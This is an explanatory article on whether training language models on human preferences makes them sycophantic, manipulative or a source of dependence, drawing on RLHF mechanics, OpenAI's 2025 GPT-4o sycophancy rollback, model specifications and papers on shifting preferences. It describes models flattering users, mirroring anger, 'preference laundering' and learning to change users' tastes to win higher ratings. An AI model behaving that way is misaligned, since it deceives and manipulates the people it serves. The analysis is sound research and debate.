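# Does training language models on human preferences manipulate users or make them dependent?

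## How is a language model trained on people's preferences?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build these models in stages. In one of the later stages, called preference-based alignment, they train the model to produce the answers that people, or models standing in for them, prefer in comparisons or ratings.

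Training on human preferences has done a lot to make language models usable, but critics think it also does harm. They argue that people tend to prefer answers that agree with them and sound warm, so a model that learns from their preferences learns to flatter, and a model that flatters well enough may manipulate its users or make them dependent on it. Defenders of the general approach reply that a preference is only evidence of what a person values, and that a model which harms people by pleasing them is badly aligned. Much of the disagreement is about what the training rewards, and how strongly.

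### The training pipeline

Training begins with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet. This model contains a lot of information but has no particular tendency to help anyone. It may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its model GPT-3 to do what users ask, and later systems largely follow the same method.

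OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. The contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts from best to worst. An earlier paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), had used a simpler version in which people picked the best of four answers. Comparing answers is more practical than writing them because, as the researcher Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of his course on this kind of training, people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves.

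Contractors cannot sit beside the model and judge every answer it will ever produce. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

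Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula divides $e^2$ (about 7.39) by $e^2 + e^1$ (about 10.11). The result is 0.73, which implies that people prefer A about 73% of the time. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

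For each comparison in its training, the reward model receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the contractor's choice. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the contractor chose A and 1.31 if the contractor chose B. Over many thousands of comparisons, training adjusts the scores until these penalties are as small as the reward model can make them.

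The comparisons record which answer a contractor picked but not why, so picking A because it was correct produces the same data as picking A because it was flattering. According to Lambert, the single number reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the contractor's culture and even the layout of the screen they used.

In the last stage the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

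$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two models' probabilities have moved. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from answers close to those of the starting model and becomes unreliable far away from them. It also keeps the model from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring replies.

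This goal has an exact solution, in which each answer's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results are rescaled. Suppose the starting model gives the two earlier answers, with scores 2 and 1, equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives A 2.7 times as often as B, which matches the original 73% human preference. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 raises the ratio to 7.4 to 1, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to about 22,000 to 1. Real training only approaches this solution, but it can still turn a mild preference among the people who compared answers into a near-certainty in the model, whether they leaned towards correctness or flattery.

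Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as the baseline.

OpenAI used this procedure to train InstructGPT in 2022, and it worked well. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3, so training on the contractors' preferences had evidently made the model somewhat more truthful. Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" in any broader sense. However, contractors who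 had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

### Whose preferences count

Annotator feedback comes from people a developer pays to compare answers, usually to prompts someone else wrote. Most of the InstructGPT prompts, for example, came from OpenAI's customers. Annotators follow written instructions and have no personal stake in the answer. The instructions can run to many pages, and according to Lambert, outsiders normally never see them. OpenAI published the InstructGPT instructions in 2022 and later removed them, but Lambert recovered a copy and hosts it.

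User feedback on a deployed model includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and, in ChatGPT, occasional choices between two answers shown side by side. Users judge replies to their own questions, sometimes about their marriage or business plan. They know the situation far better than an annotator would, but they also have more reason to enjoy hearing that they are right.

Developers can also have a language model compare the answers. People write principles or a rubric, and the model applies them to pairs of answers. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls training on these comparisons reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Human judgement still influences the comparisons through the written principles or rubric and through what the judging model has learned, which may include earlier human comparisons.

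Developers of current assistants combine these sources with rewards that don't depend on preference, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. The clearest description from a laboratory is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which says that the company scores ChatGPT's answers with several reward signals. These reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it complies with the Model Spec (OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. Before a release, OpenAI also gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their side-by-side choices and how they use it.

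OpenAI wrote this account after it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 and began withdrawing it within days because the updated model was too eager to please. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believed that the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting such behaviour, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

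Anthropic's descriptions are shorter. In the system card released with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic named both reinforcement learning from human feedback and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and listed data from paid contractors and from users who had opted in. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic wrote that training after pretraining aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, its public statement of the character it wants the model to have. Anthropic didn't name a method in the passage on training, but crowd workers still help through "preference selection".

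The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model, and *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) examines this requirement. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning". According to the summary, a user's chats may also enter training if the user sends a thumbs rating or other feedback, or otherwise agrees. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists ChatGPT conversations (subject to opt-outs), text generated by OpenAI's own models, and material from vendors and experienced professionals. It contains nothing about preference comparisons or reward signals.

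None of these documents gives the quantities that matter most to the critics' case. OpenAI states that the relative weights of its reward signals shape the final behaviour, but does not publish them. Anthropic does not disclose what proportion of its feedback comes from annotators, users and judging models. The European forms cover where data came from, but include very little about how developers used it in training. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, grades the summaries from A+ to F. It gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. It also lists 46 models for which it could find no summary. Outsiders therefore cannot work out from these documents how much of a current assistant's manner comes from users' approval, and have to infer it from experiments and the behaviour of released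 models.

### Sycophancy, mirroring and dependence

Suppose a man tells a chatbot at midnight that he is furious because his brother has again failed to repay a loan, and that he has drafted a message cutting off contact. The chatbot replies: "That's infuriating! You have every right to be done with him. Sending that message is the strongest thing you could do."

The exclamation is as angry as the man's message. Matching the emotional tone of a user's message in this way is called emotional mirroring. The praise for the message is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or sound judgement warrant. The chatbot has only one side of a family quarrel to go on, and nothing in it shows that breaking off contact is wise. Sycophancy in this sense includes more than flattery, and OpenAI counted validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive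 actions among the faults of its April update.

Mirroring and sycophancy often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A model could mirror the man's anger and then suggest that he wait until morning before sending anything, or it could tell him in a flat tone that his decision is correct.

A person is dependent on a model if they keep seeking it out, find it hard to stop, and continue even though it no longer benefits them. A single night's conversation cannot show this. The man would be dependent if he returned every night for months, tried to stop and could not, and no longer benefited from the conversations. A woman who asks the same chatbot for help with her accounts every Friday, and gets them done, relies on it as a useful tool but is not dependent on it.

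### The critics' argument in four links

The critics' case connects the training procedure to these harms through a chain of claims:

1. People who judge answers reward agreement and warmth.
2. Training on their judgements amplifies both in the model.
3. The resulting behaviour exploits users, winning their approval by working on weaknesses in their judgement.
4. Users change in how they think and act, or become dependent.

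Each link can hold or fail separately. Annotators might slightly favour agreement while other reward signals outweigh that tendency, as OpenAI believes its primary signal did before April 2025. A model might also become agreeable for other reasons, such as imitating polite text from the internet or being given a friendly character by its developer, and preference training would not be to blame for the effects. Agreeable replies need not exploit anyone, since a person can enjoy praise without giving it much weight. People could also grow dependent on a model that never flattered them, because it was patient and available late at night.

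## What do mainstream accounts say a model should be aligned with?

When defenders reply that a model which harms people by pleasing them is badly aligned, they assume that alignment has a goal other than pleasing people. Philosophers and developers have proposed several such goals, and few think users' approval is enough.

### Six possible targets

Much of the later writing on the subject starts from a list of six possible goals in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind. Gabriel separates the technical problem of getting a goal into a machine from the moral problem of choosing the goal. If the man described earlier, who is furious with his brother over an unpaid loan, asked the chatbot to make his message harsher, each goal would lead to a different reply.

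| Target | Gabriel's definition: the model does... | Applied to the man's request |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the person tells it to do | It makes the message harsher. |
| Expressed intentions | what the person means it to do | It makes his anger unmistakable but adds no threats he wouldn't carry out. |
| Revealed preferences | what the person's behaviour shows they prefer | It takes his side, because he has liked such replies before. |
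| Informed preferences | what the person would want if rational and informed | It suggests finding out why the brother hasn't paid. |
| Interests or well-being | what is objectively best for the person | It encourages him to sleep on it and not to lose a brother over a loan. |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | It also considers what would be fair to the brother. |

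Instructions fail as a target because people leave out most of what they mean. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he got exactly that. Gabriel gives the modern example of a program trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It scored highly by going in circles and never finished the race. Researchers broadly agree that a model should not take instructions so literally, and many think it should follow people's intentions instead. To do this, the model must know a lot about language and custom. Following intentions is also not always enough, because people can intend something foolish or cruel.

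Revealed preferences are the target closest to training on what users click, rate or come back to. Their practical advantages are that the data exist, economists have studied the approach for decades, and a system that tracks preferences can respond to events without waiting for instructions. But any stretch of behaviour is consistent with many goals. Someone who opens a chatbot every night may find it useful or be unable to stop, and the log of visits looks the same either way. Gabriel adds that people choose things that harm them because they don't know the consequences, are addicted, or care too little about the future.

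An informed preference is one way to define a considered preference, which is what a person would endorse on reflection rather than what they choose or rate highly in the moment. For example, someone might enjoy praise for their business plan but be annoyed to learn that the praise was empty. Developers can't observe informed preferences directly, so they have to correct the preferences they do observe, using assumptions that others may dispute. Informed preferences can also be harmful. Gabriel, following David Hume, points out that someone can know all the facts, reason well and still want to hurt themselves or others.

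A model that served people's interests would not help them harm themselves. Gabriel thinks there is fairly wide agreement that those interests include health, security, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth, and he treats avoiding damage to them as a rough boundary for acceptable AI. However, a person may benefit from something they have no right to, as in his example of theft.

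Gabriel therefore favours aligning models with values, meaning principles about what a model ought to do. These principles can combine the other targets. For example, a model could follow the user's directions within limits set by the user's interests and other people's rights, much as John Stuart Mill thought people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. By this standard, a chatbot that earns high ratings through flattery is misaligned, even if it has accurately learned what people rate highly.

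Aligning a model with values is difficult because someone has to choose them, and reasonable people disagree. Gabriel wants a fair way to select principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than having developers look for the one true morality and install it.

### Why developers use preferences at all

Developers train on preferences despite these problems, mainly because people recognise good answers more easily than they can specify them. A developer who tried to specify a good letter of condolence would miss most of what matters, but most people could choose the better of two letters. Gabriel sums up the appeal of learning from examples as "we know it when we see it". He accepts the method but denies that it removes the moral question. Someone still has to decide whose examples to use, and the people who supply them can be mistaken.

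On this view, a preference is evidence about quality that developers can weigh against other evidence. An older argument from economics gives preferences a larger role. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, traces this argument to the theory that people become better off as their preferences are satisfied. If that is right, how well people's preferences are satisfied is a workable measure of their welfare. Li also reports the standard doubt that people's preferences may rest on false beliefs or low expectations.

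Deferring to users also limits the developer's power. If a company trained its model to override people for their own good, the company would be deciding what is good for a very large number of people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) likewise argues that if OpenAI's models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what benefits society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan, and counts dwelling on the ethics of the business as a violation.

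This is a good argument for following a user's instructions, but a weaker one for training on their ratings. A user who asks for a tobacco business plan has made a decision and asked for help with it. If they then give a thumbs-up to a reply that praises the plan, they have not asked the model to flatter them in future, and may not realise that the rating could have that effect.

The argument also gives little support to training on annotators' choices, because annotators are not the users. For example, OpenAI trained InstructGPT on its contractors' preferences, and the other contractors who liked its answers were also paid to judge them. Their approval doesn't show what the public would want from a chatbot, let alone what people would want from one during a family quarrel.

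### What the developers have written down

Developers usually describe their goal in plainer terms. One common formula is that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, which Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic used in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Honesty and harmlessness limit how far a model may go to please its user. Praise for a weak business plan may feel helpful, but it is dishonest, and it is also harmful if the user then puts their savings into the plan.

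OpenAI's Model Spec is far more detailed, and the company revises it every few months. It gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override rules at the highest level, called root, in any conversation, but developers or users can change the defaults below them.

The Spec's defaults include avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI lets a model adjust some defaults on its own, such as tone and style, which the model may pick up from the way a user writes. Truthfulness and objectivity change only on explicit instruction, because OpenAI doesn't want them to "quietly drift based on vibes". In the case of the unpaid loan, the chatbot could adopt some of the man's anger without being asked, but not his judgment of his brother. Objecting to emotional mirroring itself therefore means disagreeing with the Spec, while a critic who objects only to sycophancy is asking OpenAI to follow it.

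In September 2025, OpenAI added a section on engagement, "No other objectives", in which it commits to optimising replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The promise matters because a company can profit from conversations that do nothing for the user. But to know whether it has kept the promise, OpenAI has to judge which time is beneficial, and that can be unclear. Two hours with a chatbot might help a lonely person or make their loneliness worse.

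In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. The section discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even when the user thinks of the assistant as a companion. Its examples cover emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. Because the section is at root level, users and developers cannot override it, even if they want to have or sell an all-absorbing companion. OpenAI is going against some people's preferences because it holds that the model should support their connections to the wider world.

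The same update extended the guidance on self-harm to signs of delusion and mania. The model is meant to acknowledge a person's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which include making clear that AI can't replace real-world care.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its whole Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand people's intentions and values, not just interpret the instructions they receive. The new version is close to Gabriel's proposal, since it places the user's intentions inside a framework of principles.

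The revision also shows where OpenAI thinks preferences should count. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the company removed most of its detailed rules on style because people differ in what they like, and it treats their feedback and context as evidence of what they like. A model that helps someone compare job offers may remember that they value predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it. On matters of opinion, users can ask the model to argue from a particular point of view, but it should not infer that they want this merely from what they seem to want to hear.

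The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts line by line and, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), judged them philosophically and practically similar. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. This is a weakness for sycophancy, where hard cases are common. Most people can see that a chatbot shouldn't endorse a delusion, but it is harder to say how much sympathy it should show a man whose grievance may be justified.

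Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is its constitution for Claude, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that the two companies take similar approaches. CNA also reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. The Spec had ruled out flattery for some time, but on the day OpenAI published the new version, it updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT's free and Go plans to reduce "overly flattering language", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. OpenAI had withdrawn its over-eager version of GPT-4o 18 months earlier.

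### Beyond the individual user

Gabriel's six targets mostly concern one person and one machine. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), he and Vafa Ghazavi observe that alignment research has tended to share this focus. They argue that it leaves out the political question of how people who disagree about values can find principles they all accept, so that some do not impose their views on the rest.

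In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel and his co-authors ask whether developers of assistants should consider only the user or also the preferences, goals and well-being of other people. They acknowledge that existing methods rely heavily on giving users what their choices or clicks suggest they want. They find an emerging consensus that this isn't sufficient, and they warn that models trained to satisfy users may fail to benefit society or even harm it. They cite as a precedent the pursuit of engagement online, which they link to the spread of misinformation.

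The interests of the user, the developer and everyone else can conflict, and complaints about chatbots that please their users often involve more than one of these conflicts. If the man returns every night and gets nothing from it, the developer may benefit in a way that harms him. If the chatbot comforts him by agreeing that his brother is a thief, he may benefit in a way that harms his brother. A developer could fix the first problem by ignoring engagement and still have the second, because a model designed only to make one user happy need not be fair to anyone else.

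### Average or individual preferences?

Most preference training combines many people's judgements into one score. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that the result suits an average user who doesn't exist. If 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, training will favour directness, and the model will suit the 40% badly.

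Training can exaggerate any mild preference, including this one. A 60–40 split corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1. If the starting model gives both kinds of answer equally often and $\beta$, the weight on staying close to that model, is 0.1, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. The ideal trained model then gives direct answers about 98% of the time, and the kind of answer the 40% minority prefers only about 2% of the time.

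Gârbacea also appeals to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result in economics showing that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. She concedes that the theorem doesn't formally apply to reward models, which work with continuous scores. She still infers from it that every way of combining preferences favours some people over others, so a developer can't treat averaging as neutral.

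Her alternative is to learn what each person prefers. One method splits the reward into a part shared by all users and a part specific to each user. Another leaves the model unchanged and adds notes on the user's preferences and past conversations to its prompt. She reports that personalised models do 15–30% better than ordinary ones on LaMP, a test of how well models adapt to individual users. This is evidence that personalisation helps models match people's preferences, but not that it makes people better off.

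Gârbacea accepts that personalisation creates a risk of manipulation. A model that has learned someone's values, biases and emotional weaknesses could choose the arguments most likely to work on that person. It could also engage in what she calls "preference laundering", gradually shifting a user's preferences in a direction that is commercially or politically useful to others, then appearing to serve the user's own wishes. Even without that aim, a model that satisfies someone's current preferences too well may remove the friction that would have led them to reconsider.

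She replies that averaged models manipulate people too, by making them more alike, but this stretches the meaning of "manipulate". An answer written for the average user may suit someone badly, and over time it may narrow the range of opinions in circulation. It doesn't exploit anything about that person's judgement, whereas a personalised model has the information to do so.

Her better reply is to limit what models may personalise. Factual accuracy and safety would be the same for everyone, while tone, format and level of detail could vary freely. Value-laden topics, vulnerable people and emotionally charged conversations would need safeguards, including telling users what the system has learned and letting them correct or delete it. She also suggests that models could learn people's preferences about their own preferences, since many users would rather not have their existing beliefs constantly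 confirmed.

Gârbacea argues for these limits but doesn't test them, and the cases that worry critics fit more than one of her categories. To answer the man's angry midnight message, a model has to choose a tone, which she would let it personalise freely, but the conversation is also emotionally charged, and she wants safeguards for those. She also lists engagement as a signal a personalised model could learn from, and training on engagement can reward a model for keeping him talking whether or not the conversation helps him.

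## Is satisfying a person's preferences the same as serving them?

People sometimes prefer things that do them little good. In a randomised study before the 2018 US election, people who lost access to Facebook reported greater well-being, although they had been using it by choice. Someone looking only at a log of their earlier visits might have concluded that Facebook served them well. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites the study as evidence of how widely a platform can affect its users.

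A developer who takes this seriously can keep preferences as the goal and try to measure them better, or treat them as evidence about some other goal.

### Four assumptions about preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong goal. It rejects four assumptions that it says most alignment work relies on, but it presents itself as a broad review and doesn't claim that any single argument is decisive.

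Alignment researchers usually assume that people choose whatever best satisfies their preferences, apart from random slips. The Bradley–Terry formula, for instance, assumes that an annotator usually picks the answer with the higher score and occasionally picks the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's mistakes follow patterns. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the odds are identical. Thousands of comparisons average out random slips but not biases that annotators share. If most annotators are a little too impressed by praise, collecting more of their choices only teaches the reward model that bias more precisely.

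Preferences also leave out people's reasons for having them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people judge their options by several standards, such as honesty and kindness, weigh these judgements against each other, and then choose. Sometimes the weighing fails, and someone deciding between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom may think that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good. A reward model has to give each option a number, so it either ranks one above the other or scores them equally.

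Many researchers also assume that a rational agent maximises expected utility, which means choosing the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. The usual argument is that a clever trader could lead anyone who does otherwise through a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid this trap by never accepting something worse than an offer it has already turned down. They also object that the theory covers only how to get what one wants, not what is worth wanting. A person who wants only praise, and is good at getting it, satisfies the theory. A system that maximised its score across many conversations would also have a reason to steer users towards requests that are easy to satisfy.

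For a model that serves one person, the usual goal is to satisfy that person's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this goal because preferences change over time, vary with the situation and depend on other people. Aiming for informed preferences, one of the targets on Gabriel's list, helps when people change their minds because they have learned something, but not when their preferences have adapted to an addictive or oppressive environment, or when they have deliberately taken up a new way of life. In those cases the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, so more information can't settle which to follow.

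When a model serves many people, developers usually add up everyone's preferences, and the total depends on what the developers asked. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, but adding up their answers wouldn't show that anyone should build it.

### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards that suit its social role. People expect an accountant to get the accounts right and explain them, and whether a client enjoys the meetings is weak evidence that the accountant does either. A general-purpose chatbot's role is to be a good assistant, which means not presuming to know what the user wants. A good assistant helps the user understand the options in a hard choice and leaves the decision to them. It respects the values behind a request and lets those values develop without manipulating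 them. It also takes other people into account, and might try to dissuade someone who wants to do harm out of anger. It would probably help the man who wants to cut off his brother over an unpaid loan with his message, and also give him a reason to wait before sending it.

Preferences still matter in this scheme, as data from which a model can learn the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think much existing training already works this way, even though developers describe it differently. Annotators who compare answers for helpfulness or truthfulness are judging how well each answer meets a standard, not reporting what they want for themselves. In much the same way, a teacher can give a good mark to an essay they didn't enjoy.

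If this is right, flattery gets into annotator feedback because annotators mistake pleasant answers for helpful ones. A developer can reduce these mistakes with clearer instructions or better-qualified annotators, without giving up comparisons. This defence works less well for user feedback, because nobody gives users a standard to apply when they press the thumbs-up button.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept single scores for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip or solving homework problems, where people know how to trade one value against another. Their criticism applies to assistants that help someone in many parts of life. They leave the standards for such assistants largely open, because they want everyone with a stake to negotiate them.

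Vague standards can still allow flattery until somebody defines them. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, make this criticism of the requirement that an assistant be helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic researchers who trained a model to be helpful and harmless in 2022 chose not to define either word, and wrote that "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". In another Anthropic project that year, researchers asked for the less harmful of two answers, described as the one that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely give. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that these virtues can conflict. For instance, a friendly person might praise a weak business plan when a wise one would not. They also cite an experiment in which answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers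 that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

*AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024), an earlier version of their paper, describes sycophancy as helpfulness and harmlessness gone wrong, since a model that assumes its user is right can appear helpful and harmless. It also warns that training for helpfulness makes a model seem more human. For example, "I'm sorry" suggests an emotional life that they think current models lack. They conclude that no purely technical method can align a model with human values, because values differ between communities and people keep renegotiating them. They favor smaller models with limited purposes and a larger role for law and democratic institutions.

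Part of this criticism is out of date, because OpenAI and Anthropic now publish detailed standards for their models. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also find it unclear how training on feedback could make a model more truthful, but after such training InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3 on some tasks. Their worry about annotators is harder to dismiss, because paid annotators have a reason to give the ratings they think their employer wants, even when the standard is carefully written.

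### When the model changes the person

Talking to a model may change a person's preferences, so even a perfect record of them can go out of date. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her become healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. Suppose the assistant learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it supports her bad diet. She ends up sincerely satisfied, but when she first asked for help she might have been horrified by this outcome.

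Carroll and colleagues describe such cases by modifying a Markov decision process, which is a standard mathematical model of making decisions in sequence. In the standard version, a system in state $s$ takes action $a$ and moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add $\theta$, the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their judgement. The model then has two main parts:

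$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

$T$ gives the probability of each new situation and state of mind after the system acts, so the system's actions can change the person. $R_\theta$ is the score that someone in state of mind $\theta$ gives to a step. A developer who wants the highest total score has to decide which state of mind's scores to use. This decision is easy if the same course of action is best by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach. Carroll and colleagues call all other cases normatively ambiguous, because people have to make a moral choice that the formal model doesn't settle.

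Suppose a woman asks a chatbot each week for comments on her novel. At first she rates honest advice 8 out of 10 and flattery 5. After weeks of flattery, she would rate flattery 9 and honest advice 4, whereas weeks of honest advice would leave her ratings unchanged. If the developer judges each approach by the rating she would give it afterwards, flattery scores higher, 9 to 8. If the developer uses her initial ratings for both, honest advice scores higher, 8 to 5.

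The result can also depend on how far ahead the system plans. Suppose the woman rates the advice each week by her tastes at the time, and those tastes change after four weeks. She rates flattery 5 a week for the first four weeks and 9 a week after that, and she rates honesty 8 throughout. Flattery's total is 12 points behind after four weeks, then gains a point a week and draws level in week 16. A system that maximised her total ratings would be honest with her if it planned over ten weeks, but would flatter her if it planned over a year.

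Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a simple case in which a person has two possible selves and can't return to the original after changing. If the changed person's long-run average rating is higher than any average the original person would give, a system that maximises ratings as they come in, and plans far enough ahead, will always do better by changing the person. However, planning over shorter periods doesn't remove every bad influence. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but reduces trust later, so a system that plans further ahead may avoid it when a short-sighted one wouldn't.

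Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each with a different rule about whose scores count, and find a fault in every one. The table shows how they apply to the woman and her novel, assuming her tastes would have stayed the same without the chatbot.

| Notion of alignment | What the system aims for | Result for the woman | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | High ratings from her at each moment | Flattery, over more than 16 weeks | It pays to make people easier to please. |
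| Final reward | A high rating of the whole course from her last self | Flattery, 9 to 8 | Earlier selves count for nothing, so the system may influence her freely. |
| Initial reward | A high rating of the whole course from her first self | Honesty, 8 to 5 | It holds people to old preferences. |
| Natural shifts reward | High ratings from the person she would have become without the system | Honesty, 8 to 5 | People can also change for the worse unaided, and the system can't aim higher. |
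| Constrained real-time reward | High ratings at each moment, without altering how her tastes develop | Honesty | It often permits little except inaction. |
| Myopic reward | A high rating for the next reply | Honesty, 8 to 5 | It still favours influence that pays off at once. |
| Privileged reward | High ratings from one self whose judgement is "correct" | Depends on the self | Someone has to decide which self is correct. |
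| ParetoUD | Only courses that every possible self likes at least as much as inaction | Depends on how she rates silence | Often only inaction qualifies. |

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD, which stands for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. Suppose both of the woman's selves rate getting no advice at 7. Her first self rates flattery below 7 and her later self rates honesty below 7, so the chatbot has to stay silent. If both selves rated silence at 3, honesty and flattery would each qualify, and the rule would not determine which to use because each self prefers a different one.

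Letting the first self decide can go badly, even though it may look safest here. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek badly wants to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that follows his original ambition encourages him to become one, and continues to do so after he has come to dislike the life. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned a troubled user's current preferences could reinforce unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question.

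The woman's ratings could also describe a change most people would welcome. Suppose a reader first rates light novels 8 and difficult ones 5, and after weeks of encouragement rates light ones 4 and difficult ones 9. Many people would call that an education. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that changing the story while keeping the mathematics can turn a sinister influence into a desirable one. Flattering the woman seems worse than educating the reader partly because it gives her a false belief about her novel, which her ratings don't record.

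Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary preference training to final reward because annotators judge an answer after reading it, so a model may learn to win them over by flattering them or hiding information. But annotators usually compare single answers to other people's prompts, which gives a model no direct reward for changing a user over several weeks. User feedback is closer to the woman's case, because the person whose tastes change also gives the ratings. Retraining on fresh ratings may not help, since someone who has come to like flattery will ask for more of it. Carroll and colleagues' deliberately simple examples show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people.

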